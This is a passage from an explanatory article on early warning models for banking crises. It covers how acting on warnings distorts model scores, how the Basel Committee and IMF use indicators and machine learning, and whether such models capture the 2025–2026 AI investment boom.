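Successful warnings distort a model's test scores as well as its training data. If officials acted on all 76 of the trees' correct warnings and averted the crises behind 19 of them, the record would show 57 correct warnings and 227 false alarms. The share of correct warnings would fall from 27 to 20 percent, although the model had not changed. Comparisons between models would also be distorted if officials followed the logit and ignored the trees. Policy would turn some of the logit's correct warnings into false alarms, while crises that only the trees had flagged would still happen and count in the trees' favour.

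The problem may be smaller for the capital buffer than for other measures, because the Basel Committee describes the buffer's main aim as protecting banks from the bust, and any restraint on the boom as a side benefit. But crisis lists record bank failures, heavy losses and state support. If better-capitalised banks absorb their losses without help, a bust that would once have been listed as a crisis may appear only as a recession.

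Tests on old data largely avoid this distortion, at least from the buffer, because the Basel Committee introduced the buffer only in 2010. A live track record, which Diebold regards as the only fully convincing test, is most affected. Central banks could limit the distortion by publishing each warning with its date and the action that followed, and by scoring models on bank losses as well as declared crises.

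### What central banks and the IMF use

Official practice is simpler than the research. The Basel Committee expects authorities to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap as a common starting point for setting the countercyclical capital buffer, disclose it regularly and then apply judgement. The gap need not dominate the decision, and authorities may use any other information, such as asset prices, funding costs and surveys of credit conditions. They should be wary when the gap rises only because GDP has fallen. The Committee also encourages them to review the buffer at least quarterly, which reduces the risk that the credit cycle turns before the buffer is in place. The BIS regularly monitors aggregate credit indicators as early warnings, and Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household and cross-border debt also contain useful information.

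The International Monetary Fund has gone furthest towards machine learning. Its Vulnerability Exercise assesses the near-term risk of external, fiscal, financial and real-sector crises in all member countries. *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff compared the candidate models on data held out from training. Random forests performed best in most cases, and the signals approach in the others. Country teams receive a breakdown of what drives each risk score and add their own judgement before the IMF settles on an assessment.

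*Predicting Fiscal Crises* (Hellwig, 2021), a related IMF study of government debt crises, found that the econometric approaches used in many policy applications could not beat a simple rule of thumb on new data, whereas machine learning methods (penalised regressions, random forests and boosted trees) did significantly better. These methods, like the winners in the Vulnerability Exercise, are not deep networks.

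The two institutions' choices make sense given how a false alarm affects each of them. The IMF uses its scores to spot emerging risks and direct its resources, so a false alarm mostly wastes analysts' time. With such a low R, the IMF can easily accept a less transparent model. A national authority that raises the buffer imposes costs on banks, and those banks can demand reasons.

### Readings for 2025 and 2026

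BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), published in June, raises concerns about the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) without giving a crisis probability from an early warning model. It relies on spending and lending figures and on earlier investment booms, such as Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. It reports that the five largest operators of AI data centres are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their earnings and free cash flow cannot keep up with this spending, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. Some chip makers and data centre operators also buy stakes in AI laboratories, which in return commit to buying chips or computing power from them. Lending to AI and information technology firms by direct lending funds, which operate outside the banking system, has quadrupled in five years.

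Published model readings for these two years are hard to find. The closest substitute is an official decision, the Reserve Bank of India's *Review of Requirement of Counter-Cyclical Capital Buffer* (2026). In May 2026 the bank reviewed its indicators, the main one being the credit-to-GDP gap, and concluded that it did not need to activate the buffer, but it did not publish the indicators' values.

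Even if readings from the standard models were available, they might not reflect the AI boom, because the models use national totals, which one industry's borrowing may hardly move. Assuming GDP of about 30 trillion dollars, US business debt would have to grow over three years by at least 2.7 trillion dollars more than it needs to keep pace with GDP to cross the debt threshold for the business red zone of Greenwood and colleagues. That is well above the five companies' total AI spending in 2025 and 2026, only part of which they borrow. The country could still be in the red zone, since other firms borrow too.

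The models also predict banking crises, but the BIS points out that earlier booms like the one in AI ended in recessions, and much of today's lending comes from outside the banks. A model could correctly give a low probability of a banking crisis just before an AI bust. Losses could instead reach banks through their loans to private credit funds, but the historical data contain few examples of this. Wiseman and colleagues say that machine learning, including their own models, cannot predict crises whose shocks or transmission channels have not occurred before.
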